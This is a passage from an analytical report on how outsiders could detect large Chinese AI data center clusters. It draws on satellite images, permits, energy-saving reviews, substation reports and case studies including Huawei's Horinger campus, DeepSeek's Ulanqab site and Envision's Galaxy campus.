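Epoch took the starting dates from satellite images. Some satellites record each color a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan leaves colored streaks in the picture. Epoch saw these streaks on some of the cooling towers and took them as a sign that the buildings were operating. It also noticed cars parked in front of Building 4. The completion filing for Building 2 came about five weeks after an image had shown little construction activity. The filing confirmed that the building was finished but not that it contained servers, so Epoch added three months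 for installing them.

#### How the estimate depends on official figures

Epoch's method is only partly independent of official data, though Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* and TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio* both describe it as independent. Epoch counts and measures the cooling equipment to work out how much heat the buildings can remove. Xataka reports a result of 286 MW for the four buildings with dense cooling. Epoch then multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the Horinger New Area, to get the 216 MW in the table.

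The 76% occupancy rate covers many companies, and Huawei's own rate could be quite different. Its three working buildings would have about 224 MW of IT power if they were full and about 112 MW if they were half full, instead of 170 MW. The most precise-looking estimate of a Chinese AI campus therefore depends on the campus's own occupancy rate, which an outsider cannot check from overhead images.

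The cooling model has its own error. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch expects its estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of a site's true IT power about 80% of the time, which for an estimate of 170 MW means a range of 121 to 238 MW.

Two other figures are consistent with a site this large. According to Xataka, Epoch compared its estimate with 304 MW of substation capacity and 230 MW of backup generators. The generators provide less than the 286 MW of cooling capacity, but operators don't always install enough backup for the whole load.

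The number of chips is less certain than the power. Epoch estimates that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, according to TecnoAndroid. Without a count at the site, Epoch inferred these numbers from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation.

#### Checking the campus against local records

The zone's published computing total provides an independent check. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026), an EFE news agency report, gives about 150,000 P for the Horinger zone, of which 146,000 P is for AI. Epoch puts Huawei's campus alone at 160,000 P in 8-bit arithmetic, which is more than the published total for the whole zone. In 16-bit arithmetic, the campus would have half that, or 55% of the zone's AI total. Local officials therefore probably count in 16-bit, unless they leave out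 part of Huawei's computing.

If officials updated this total every month, Building 5 would have stood out. Epoch estimates that it added the equivalent of 40,000 H100s, or about 40,000 P. The increase would be harder to see in the total for all of Inner Mongolia, which reached 363,000 P in August 2026 after growing almost fourfold in two years.

Epoch assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, so the campus would need 420 to 490 MW in 2028. If the 304 MW substation is the only one, Huawei must enlarge it or build another before Building 6 can run at full power. Either project would need an environmental report, which should appear well before February 2028. The campus's energy-saving review would be even more useful, because outsiders could compare the expected consumption in it with Epoch's estimate.

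An outsider would have to confirm that the substation belongs to Huawei. EFE's reporters saw a 220-kilovolt substation under construction in Horinger, but it was for China Mobile. The zone has 62 data center projects at various stages, so a large new substation near Huawei's buildings could easily serve a neighboring project.

With Building 2 running, Huawei's campus would need about 260 to 300 MW of facility power at full load, making it about the size of the 300 MW cluster. Huawei made the campus public three years in advance. A company that wants to show it can build AI computing without American chips has little reason to hide such a site.

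### DeepSeek in Ulanqab

DeepSeek has not announced its data center, but its job ads pointed to the site before any news report described its size. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reported in April that the company was advertising several senior jobs in Ulanqab, with pay of up to 30,000 yuan a month. The ads revealed the city and the site's likely purpose, since a company that develops AI models has few other reasons to hire data center managers there. They did not indicate how much power the site would use.

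People familiar with the project told Bloomberg its size about three and a half months later. The report gave a capacity of 1 GW and a partial start by the end of 2027 or early 2028, according to the summary in Oladimeji (2026), *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China*. The cost and construction schedule remained unclear, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*.

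TechNode (2026) later reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at the site, to answer users' requests rather than for training. Epoch's forecast for Building 6 in Horinger implies about 1.8 kW of IT power for each chip of this type. At that rate, 160,000 chips would need about 285 MW, between a quarter and a third of the planned gigawatt. This is consistent with TechNode's description of the chips as only part of the site's eventual capacity. The first order alone would fill a cluster slightly larger than the 300 MW one.

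These reports are less independent than they look. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) relies on another job ad and on Bloomberg's report, so it isn't official confirmation of the project, even though the newspaper is state-run. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

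The exact location is not public either, according to the industry directory Data Center Map's entry *DeepSeek Ulanqab*. An outsider would have to search the whole city and could easily find a false match. World Construction Network lists an "Ulanqab Intelligent Computing Center" with 22,000 racks, due for completion in the fourth quarter of 2027. The date fits DeepSeek's plan, and the size could too. The center would need about a gigawatt if each rack drew 45 kW, which is possible for AI servers, but only 176 MW at 8 kW per rack.

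There is no known link between this project and DeepSeek. Developers plan almost 90 data centers in Ulanqab, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, which describes a visit by CNN. Several could be due at about the same time. CNN's reporters could read the names of Huawei, Kuaishou and VNET on the buildings, so a visitor to the city can identify some sites faster than an outsider working from documents.

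Official records of DeepSeek's site should exist soon, if they don't already. Huawei's first building in Horinger took 20 months from land clearing to operation, and a recent project in Ulanqab took little more than a year. At those speeds, DeepSeek would have to pass the energy-saving review and then start building between the spring and the end of 2026 to have part of its site running by the end of 2027. A search for DeepSeek's Chinese name, 深度求索, might find nothing, as with Chindata's sites.

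### Z.ai's missing gigawatt

Even less is public about Z.ai's site, although it should be easier to find because it is supposedly finished. In the second half of 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company had completed a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* attributes the news to one person familiar with the matter, who said Z.ai would use the site to train its GLM models but didn't disclose where it is, what it cost or when construction began.

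A completed gigawatt site would have more than four times the IT power that Epoch estimates for VNET's campus in Ulanqab. It would need about 1,100 MVA of transformer capacity in use, probably at several 220-kilovolt substations or one 500-kilovolt station. The environmental reports for these stations should have appeared before construction, and the buildings would be visible in satellite images. An outsider who didn't know the province or city would have to search such reports for most of the country.

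The supply of chips also makes it unlikely that much of the site is running. Epoch's estimates for Huawei's campus in Horinger work out to about 1.5 kW of IT power per chip. At that rate, a full site would hold roughly 550,000 chips if the gigawatt is facility power, or 670,000 if it is IT power. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in the previous year, so one customer would have needed more than two thirds of them. Z.ai may also use other Chinese chips, but "1 GW" more likely describes the buildings and their power supply than the computers inside.

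A mostly empty site would hardly show up in electricity statistics. At 100 MW, it would use less than 0.9 TWh a year, which could be a small part of the growth in electricity use in a city like Ulanqab.

Z.ai's accounts may be the best place to look for evidence of the site, because the company has sold shares in Hong Kong and has to report to investors. The accounts should show the cost of the site among the company's assets if it owns the site, or the rent it has committed to pay if it doesn't.

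### Sites whose owners wanted attention

Other companies have been much more open about their sites, but the published figures don't always agree. Envision, a maker of wind turbines and other energy equipment, opened its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab on 6 August 2026 and told Global Times that the planned capacity was 2 GW. SemiAnalysis, a research company that visited the site in September, puts its IT power at 800 MW by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*.

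Sources also disagree about the first phase's power capacity. SemiAnalysis puts it at 120 MW, while Lebanon 24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, a summary of an Al Jazeera investigation, gives nearly 200 MW. At a PUE of 1.2, 120 MW of IT power would need only about 144 MW of facility power, so cooling doesn't explain the gap.

Envision also says the campus can hold a million AI chips. At 1.5 to 1.8 kW each, they would need 1.5 to 1.8 GW of IT power. The claim is plausible for the 2 GW plan, but not for the 800 MW expected in 2027.

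The opening date needs the same caution. Al Jazeera's satellite images show farmland and a small village at the site in July 2025. Envision declared the campus open in August 2026, but customers received the first phase only in late October, according to Lebanon 24. An outsider who treated the opening ceremony as the start of computing would have been almost three months early.

The wind farms' capacity is consistent with the expected power demand. They have a capacity of 420 MW, and Envision expects them to cover over 60% of the electricity for the first two phases, which together should draw 240 MW. At a typical 35 to 40% of full output, the turbines would generate 1.3 to 1.5 TWh a year. A constant load of 240 MW uses 2.1 TWh a year, so the wind farms would cover 61 to 70% of it.

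But this publicity doesn't identify the users. SemiAnalysis mentions two unnamed internet companies. VNET has described its Ulanqab campus as designed for large language models and training-related requests, also without naming the users, and Epoch AI can say only that ByteDance possibly owns the chips.

In April 2026 the solar developer Jinko Power announced a computing center in Zhongwei with 1 GW of IT power and a budget of 24.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026). The company's shares rose by about 40% that week, so it benefited from the announcement before it had built anything.

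Jinko's $3.6 billion budget suggests that the company would not buy the chips itself. In Epoch's cost model, each gigawatt costs about $12 billion for construction and another $26 billion for servers and networks. SemiAnalysis found that Envision built for a fifth of what comparable American projects cost, so Jinko's budget could pay for the buildings and power equipment, but not for hundreds of thousands of AI chips as well. An outsider would still need to find out who will supply the chips.

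### Comparing the cases

| Site | Early public trace | Place | Size | Timing | Purpose | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yiwu | Official approvals, late 2024 | County and compound | 115,000 chips planned | Partly running by July 2025 | AI, with chip models named | How many chips arrived |
| Huawei, Horinger | Ceremony, October 2023 | Exact site | About 170 MW of IT power | First building running in June 2025 | AI on Huawei's chips | How full the buildings are |
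| DeepSeek | Job ads, April 2026 | City | 1 GW planned | Partial start in late 2027 or early 2028 | Mainly answering users | Exact site and legal owner |
| Z.ai | Unnamed source, second half of 2026 | None | 1 GW reported | Partly running | Training | Location and real load |
| Envision Galaxy | Satellite images from July 2025 | Exact site | 120 to 200 MW in the first phase | Delivered in October 2026 | AI for two customers | The customers |
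| Jinko Power | Company announcement, April 2026 | City | 1 GW planned | No date in the coverage | AI and other computing | Who will use it |

Yiwu is the only one of these cases in which outsiders found the projects mainly through official approvals, and those projects were small compared with the gigawatt plans in the table. The approvals reliably showed that the projects existed and where they were, but were misleading about their size because the companies described chips they didn't have. At Horinger, by contrast, the existence and location were public from the start, and outsiders spent most of their effort measuring the size.

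Actual capacity is smaller than planned capacity at nearly every site. The running phase in Yiwu had 6% of the computing that Bloomberg found in the plans for the whole region, and Galaxy's first phase is at most a tenth of the 2 GW plan. Z.ai's site probably runs far below a gigawatt. An outsider should therefore record planned, built and running capacity separately, and assume that an unexplained headline figure is the planned one.

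Job ads and suppliers' announcements are also worth searching, although no authority publishes them. DeepSeek named the city in its job ads months before Bloomberg's report. The cooling company's announcement showed that part of a cluster in Yiwu was running, which the approvals could not show.

### The sites no one has found

All six cases are known because someone wanted publicity, talked to a reporter or filed a document that a reporter read. A site that avoided all three would be missing from the table, so the sample is biased and an outsider can't calculate a success rate from it.

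Epoch's database has a similar bias in how it first finds sites. Its researchers find data centers through company announcements, news, other databases, social media and their own earlier work, then study them using satellite images and permits. The images sometimes reveal a neighboring site. While searching for a Meta data center in Ohio, the researchers found buildings owned by Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch acknowledges that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in any news report, rumor or database. It thinks larger ones are more likely to attract attention, and is especially worried about missing many sites below 100 MW.

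In the United States, developers usually need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permits often list the number of generators and the power of each. Some governments put no such documents online, which makes it hard for Epoch to judge a site's future before construction begins. Epoch adds a planned site to its database only after work has started, so it would leave out an approved Chinese project on empty land even if the approval were public.

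Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing in September 2026, across 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Epoch compares the computing at known sites with a total based on chip sales. This partly corrects for the bias toward known sites, because the total includes a hidden cluster's chips if they appear in Epoch's sales data. Smuggled or secretly produced chips could still be missing from the total.

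The 46% is a share of computing power, so a few very large campuses count for more than many small ones. Most of the sites in the database are American, and coverage of China could be much lower, so the figure doesn't give the chance of finding a cluster there.

Comparing a count of Chinese plans with official figures gives a rough idea of how much such a count can miss. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified more than 750,000 P of projected computing and 856 organizations involved in building AI data centers. At the end of 2025, the National Data Administration reported 1.59 million P of AI computing in operation. The projected total was about half the official one, even though it included projects that might never open. Some of the gap may come from counting at a lower numerical precision, and some from projects that companies planned after the report.

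The sample also lacks secret sites run by a ministry or the military. Every site in the table belongs to a company or to a local development project that wanted customers, investors or subsidies. These cases therefore can't show whether published records would reveal a secret site, and better coverage of commercial sites would not change that.

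## Whether an outsider would spot a new 300-megawatt cluster

In all the known cases, searchers started with a lead, so these cases don't show how well the records would work without one. Suppose a cluster with 300 MW of facility power starts up on 1 January 2028 after 12 to 20 months of construction, about as long as recent projects in Ulanqab and Horinger took. Suppose also that an outsider who has heard nothing about the site checks the published records as they come out.

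### The test, record by record

| Record | Existence | Place | Size | Timing | Purpose | When it would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National and provincial plans | No | Region at most | No | No | No | 2026 |
| Project filing | A proposal | County or park | Sometimes, often in racks or P | Sometimes | Often, from the name | Late 2026 at the latest |
| Energy-saving review opinion | An approved project | County or park | Yes, if it gives consumption | No | Usually | January 2027 at the latest |
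| Environmental report for the substation | A planned connection | Exact site | Upper limit | Construction period | Only from names | May 2027 at the latest |
| Grid company tender | A weak hint | Nearest public substation | Upper limit for the area | Delivery date | No | 2027, if at all |
| Listed company's filings | Yes, if it owns or rents out the site | Usually the city | Rent, budget or planned power | Sometimes | Partly | Any time |
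| Completion record | A finished substation | Exact site | Transformers installed | Yes | No | Around January 2028 |
| City electricity statistics | A large new load | City | Roughly | Afterwards | Industry only | Second half of 2028 |
| Energy inspection list | An operating facility | Building | Only that it exceeds 2 MW | Afterwards | Data center | August 2029 |

The energy-saving review is the earliest record likely to give a reliable figure for the cluster's size. Because the developer has to pass it before construction, an outsider who found the review opinion promptly would have at least a year's warning. The substation report might appear only seven or eight months before the cluster starts up if the substation takes six months to build, as the plan for the Datong park allows.

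An outsider could estimate the cluster's size better from the review opinion and the substation report together than from either alone. Suppose the review opinion gives an expected consumption of 1.84 TWh a year and the substation report lists two 333 MVA transformers. The transformers could carry 600 MW together, or 300 MW if one is a spare. The expected consumption averages 210 MW, which is 70% of 300 MW but only 35% of 600 MW. Few developers would plan to use only a third of their capacity, so 300 MW is the better estimate.

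Having several records to look for helps less than it seems to, because they tend to be missing from the same places. As an invented example, suppose an outsider has a 60% chance of finding each of three documents (the filing, the review opinion and the substation report). If the chances were independent, the outsider would miss all three only 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if a quarter of counties put nothing online that the outsider can open, and each document has an independent 80% chance of being found in the other counties, the outsider would miss all three about 26% of the time, even though the average chance for each document is still 60%.

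A new cluster might also show up in water statistics. Data centers in Ulanqab used 1.54 million cubic meters in 2025, or 0.33% of the city's consumption, according to Xinhua figures in El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). If they used roughly 5 TWh of electricity that year, they used about 0.3 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate the cluster would need some 550,000 cubic meters a year, more than a third of the 2025 total. But an outsider couldn't trace the increase to one site, and a different cooling system could change the amount greatly.

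### A private company's site in a hub

A private cluster in a place like Ulanqab would normally have a project filing, an energy-saving review, completion records, and an environmental report for its substation. If it had its own wind or solar plant, it would have approvals for that too. The company would probably also want some publicity.

An outsider who checked the right county's websites every month would probably find a new 300 MW cluster before it started up. Checking once a year might not be enough, because a site that is small when first found can reach 300 MW before the next search. At Envision's Galaxy campus, about 15 months passed between satellite images showing farmland and the delivery of the first phase. Lebanon 24 reports that the second phase is due in the second quarter of 2027.

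An outsider who finds the right county may also need to check others. Galaxy's wind farms are about 80 kilometers apart, according to Tom's Hardware, so one local government could approve a cluster's buildings and another its power plants.

An outsider would find it harder to establish the cluster's size and purpose than its existence. With almost 90 data centers planned in Ulanqab, there would be many candidates, often under the names of unfamiliar local companies. If two internet companies rented the site, as at Galaxy, the developer's documents might not name either. The outsider would probably find an AI-capable site of about the right size in time, but not learn who will use it.

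### A telecom operator's existing campus

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, the three state-owned telecom operators, already have large campuses in the hubs. If one of them added the 300 MW cluster to a campus, an outsider would already know the location but would find it hard to notice that the site had changed.

The operator would normally file a new project and pass a new energy-saving review for the expansion. If it only put AI servers into halls that an earlier review covered, it might not need a new building or a new review. But few campuses are likely to have 300 MW of spare capacity, so the operator would probably have to enlarge its substation or add a new one, like the one being built for China Mobile in Horinger. An environmental report for that work would show an outsider that the campus was about to grow, but not whether the new load was AI, cloud storage or ordinary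 telephone and internet services.

All three operators are listed companies, and their budgets may be a better clue than their permits. Epoch AI's cost model gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so 250 MW would cost about $9.5 billion, or 67 billion yuan. China Mobile planned to spend about 37 billion yuan on computing in all of 2025. Even if Chinese costs are half that estimate, the cluster would take up most of a budget that size. An outsider would see the increase in the annual report, but not which campus it was for, and the operator could spread the cost over several years.

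The operators also buy servers through public tenders. In 2024 China Mobile sought nearly 8,000 AI servers, or about 64,000 chips at eight per server. At 1.5 kW per chip, they would need roughly 96 MW of IT power. The 300 MW cluster would need about 2.6 times as many chips. A tender that large would be easy to notice, but if it were a national purchase, the servers may go to many sites.

An outsider would therefore probably learn that the operator was buying a lot of AI equipment and that one of its campuses was expanding. They would need luck, or a local news item about where the servers went, to connect the equipment to that campus.

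### A site treated as a state secret

If a ministry or the military built the cluster and classified it, the site would still have approvals, a connection application, a supply plan and meter readings, but they would all be closed. An outsider should not expect to find an online filing or a review opinion, because of the exemptions for secret projects. At most, the published records might include an expansion of a public substation that also serves other customers, or a city total that includes the site's consumption.

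An outsider working from documents alone would probably not identify this site, and failing to find it would be weak evidence that it doesn't exist. In another invented example, an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain county has a hidden commercial cluster. If a search of the records would find such a cluster 75% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 1.3%. If the cluster is secret and the same search would find it only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 4.5%.

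The United States also has classified data centers, but its public budgets can reveal them. The National Security Agency's data center in Bluffdale, Utah, which needs about 65 MW, appeared in public military construction budgets before work began. China's published defense budget is not nearly detailed enough to show a single building.

### What an outsider would have in the United States

American grid operators and utilities publish information about large customers waiting for power. Epoch AI used a 2024 report by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, on new loads, many of which were large data centers. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, publishes the total power requested by large customers that have asked to connect. That total passed 200 GW in late 2025, more than twice the grid's record peak demand, so most of the requests can't become working sites.

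A utility sometimes goes further and names the customer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites a May 2025 announcement in which the Memphis utility MLGW said that the AI company xAI was receiving 150 MW at one site and had requested another 150 MW, which MLGW expected to supply that fall. An outsider could learn the customer, the site, the date and the total size of 300 MW from this announcement alone.

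The nearest Chinese substitute is the quarterly notice of spare capacity in the distribution grid. It doesn't name customers, and it normally doesn't cover the 220-kilovolt level where the cluster would connect. Substation tenders and press items like the one about Shaoguan provide some of the missing information, but grid companies decide what to put in a press item.

Another American source is the case file that a state regulator opens when a utility wants to build something for a new customer. In autumn 2024, Entergy Louisiana asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve three gas power plants totaling about 2.3 GW, mainly to serve one data center in Richland Parish. The application was public about a month before Meta announced the site. Other parties could then question the utility about the costs and who would pay them. The commission approved the plants in August 2025.

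In China, the closest equivalent in substance to the American case file is the energy-saving review opinion, in which an authority decides whether a project may use a stated amount of energy. But the opinion would not show which power lines the grid company has to build or what they cost, and opponents cannot question the developer in public. A stock exchange's questions to a company buying a data center look more like the American file. The exchange asks them only when a listed company makes a deal or reports something the exchange wants explained, so they may come years after the site opens.

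The third American record is the air permit for backup generators. Plans for one site in Project Rainier, Amazon's group of data centers for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 emergency diesel generators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. If each produced 2.5 MW, a common size, they would supply almost 600 MW. A permit normally gives the actual rating, so an outsider wouldn't have to assume one. Permit applications can also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned, which help an outsider estimate the site's eventual size.

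In China, the substitute is the substation's environmental report, which shows where the power will arrive and the maximum load the transformers can carry. The report doesn't have to cover the generators or the server halls. An outsider can count the generators in a satellite image once they are in place, but the image won't show their rated capacity.

#### Gaps in the American records

American records are far from complete. State and local rules vary, so some construction documents are not public, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A person who works on data center deals told the newsletter Slow Boring that companies treat some of the information needed to measure construction as trade secrets. Developers also use vague names in planning papers, such as "Project Nova" and "Light Industrial", according to Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech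 is secretly building*. Vague names can therefore make a keyword search fail in Ohio, as they do in Datong.

Outsiders in the United States also benefit from neighbors who often monitor the sites themselves. In Memphis, opponents of xAI's site had it photographed from an aircraft, and complaints about what the pictures showed led the company to remove equipment. Antena 3 reports that CNN's reporters found no public opposition to data centers in China. Some residents of Ulanqab said they had benefited from the construction. Residents who are content, or who see no point in objecting, have little reason to collect documents and post them online.

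### How many of the leads would be false

An outsider who searched all these records would find many sites that never open. The numbers in this example are invented to show how the errors add up.

Suppose companies announce 50 large projects and build 10 of them. An outsider flags every project that has one type of record, such as an environmental report for a substation. This flags 8 of the 10 projects that are built and 12 of the 40 that aren't. Of the 20 flagged projects, 40% are built, compared with 20% of all announced projects, but most of the flagged projects are still false alarms.

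Suppose the outsider then checks a second, independent record with the same error rates, so that 80% of real projects and 30% of false ones pass. On average, 6.4 of the 8 real projects and 3.6 of the 12 false ones would pass both checks.

| Rule for flagging a project | Real projects flagged, of 10 | False alarms, of 40 | Share of flagged projects that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every announcement | 10 | 40 | 20% |
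| First record only | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Both records | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |
| Either record | 9.6 | 20.4 | 32% |

Requiring both records cuts false alarms by 70% but raises the number of real projects missed from 2 to 3.6. Accepting either record misses almost no real projects but produces a long list of mostly false leads. An outsider can sensibly use the looser rule to decide which counties to watch, then apply the stricter one before telling anyone that a cluster exists.

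The improvement depends on the second record being independent of the developer's filing. Checking against a news story that repeats the filing would leave the same 20 projects, and the share of real ones would stay at 40%. The energy-saving review is only partly independent, because the developer supplies the figures for both. A completion record or a satellite image is better, since a developer who only wanted subsidies would have no finished building.

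The example also uses a generous estimate of how many projects are real. Most announced sites are much smaller than 300 MW, so perhaps only one of the 50 would be a working cluster of that size. With the same error rates, only 5% of the sites that passed the first check would be real, and 13% of those that passed both. A third independent check would raise the share only to 28%. A match in two documents is therefore a reason to look more closely but a poor basis for an accusation.

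### What satellite images add

Once documents have narrowed the search to a small area, an outsider can use satellite images to check whether the building exists. The Federation of American Scientists says commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. A single set of images of the Tianfu zone's starting areas, which cover more than 1,000 square kilometers, would cost at least $15,000. Images of a 10-square-kilometer industrial park would cost as little as $150 if the seller accepted such a small order. With the coordinates from a substation report, an outsider could afford to check the site repeatedly.

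An outsider could also use free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Their resolution is only about ten meters, but that is enough to see land clearing and large new buildings. Epoch AI found some of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi by scanning a county that news reports had named, then comparing the buildings with an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana.

The Federation of American Scientists compared images with documents at two sites and found errors in opposite directions. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of a 100 MW data center were complete. An image from 3 April shows that parts of the foundation were still missing, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also pushed back its schedule. It first expected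 the center to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines at its Memphis site, but aerial pictures showed 35 in April 2025. Assuming turbines of equal size, an outsider relying on the permits would have underestimated the site's own generating capacity by more than half. In October, after complaints and a new permit, 12 turbines were visible.

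An approval for the 300 MW cluster would not prove that it was being built or limit its size. Images taken every few months could show whether the developer had cleared the land, finished the roof and installed the cooling equipment. If the review opinion described a 300 MW data center but images from mid-2027 still showed an empty field, the outsider could stop expecting it to start up in January 2028.

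Images can also help show what a site is for. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Epoch AI found enough cooling for AI in the west and south zones but not in the north zone, although the company began clearing all three at the same time. A project filing for the whole campus might not make that distinction.

Without documents, the same images are much harder to interpret. The Ajman site had two fenced construction yards in May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement, but nothing in them pointed to a data center. Chinese sites can be harder still. Epoch AI looks for outdoor cooling, rows of generators and a substation, but notes that Chinese substations are often covered by a rectangular building. Huawei's largest data center, in Guizhou, looks like a European town, with a clock tower and an arched bridge. The Taipei Times (2026) mentions its constant hum as the clue that it is a data center.

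Estimating a building's power from its cooling equipment requires identifying that equipment correctly. Epoch once estimated an unrealistic 1.5 GW for the building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Galaxy has a newer design in which air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers share one water loop and need no conventional central chillers. An outsider with the energy-saving opinion could notice if an estimate from the images was far too high.

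### Can a site this large stay hidden?

Epoch AI argues that gigawatt-scale data centers are very hard to keep secret. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers from several organizations in July 2025, and Epoch doubts that anyone could vet everyone on such a project. The cooling equipment also has to be outside to release heat. Epoch therefore thinks the common comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project is misleading. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) also treats cooling equipment as the main reason outsiders can find large sites.

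Much of this also applies to a 300 MW site. If the workforce scales with capacity from the 1.2 GW planned at Abilene, about 750 people would still work there. The transformers, generators and cooling units would come from suppliers with their own employees and their own reasons to advertise, like the cooling company in Yiwu.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* also argues that large data centers are too big to build in secret, and that money, suitable sites and chips are scarce. But it is about developers who want to hide from their own government, which can track chip purchases and get information from cloud companies. The Chinese government would know about a ministry's cluster from the start, and an outsider trying to find it doesn't have those powers.

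The opposing view is that a state can withhold records it controls exactly when they matter. Local governments publish project approvals today partly because they want investors. If China had signed an agreement limiting AI computing and wanted to break it, the officials in charge would have a reason to withhold those approvals. The records' performance in Yiwu is weak evidence of how much they would reveal then. An outsider would notice if publication stopped completely. But if only one project's papers were missing, the outsider would see dozens of normal filings from the same zone and might conclude that the records were still reliable.

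This objection is strongest for sites begun after the authorities have decided to restrict information. It is weaker for sites already under way. Most of the records for a cluster due to start up in January 2028 should have appeared by mid-2027, so if officials tried to hide it that autumn, outsiders would already have saved copies. To keep the cluster out of the records entirely, officials would have to decide on secrecy a year or two before it ran, when they might still want the investment.

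The technical evidence partly supports both sides. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and failed only on smaller ones. They also conclude that no one can fully rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest of these would be difficult to conceal. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so the cluster's 250 MW of IT power could supply about 190,000, which is above the range where Koopmanschap and Barten see the most doubt. But because so many AI chips have no known owner, chip counts alone could not rule out a hidden cluster this large.

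The classifier's success shows that someone who already has a picture of a large data center can recognize it. But the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, and China covers 9.6 million square kilometers. Epoch's searches usually start from a lead. Withholding documents would remove many of the leads an outsider could use to decide where to look, though the building itself would be just as visible.

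Epoch's argument is therefore convincing for governments with their own satellites and intelligence services, which can search large areas and follow up suspicious sites. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining images with suppliers' documents, open sources and inspections of suspect sites, but still expects well-hidden facilities with strong operational security to be hard to detect. An outsider has no right to inspect sites. Published records probably make up for that when the cluster is commercial, but finding a secret one would most likely depend on a tip from a worker or supplier, or on a lucky image. The outsider might not learn of it until long after it had started up.
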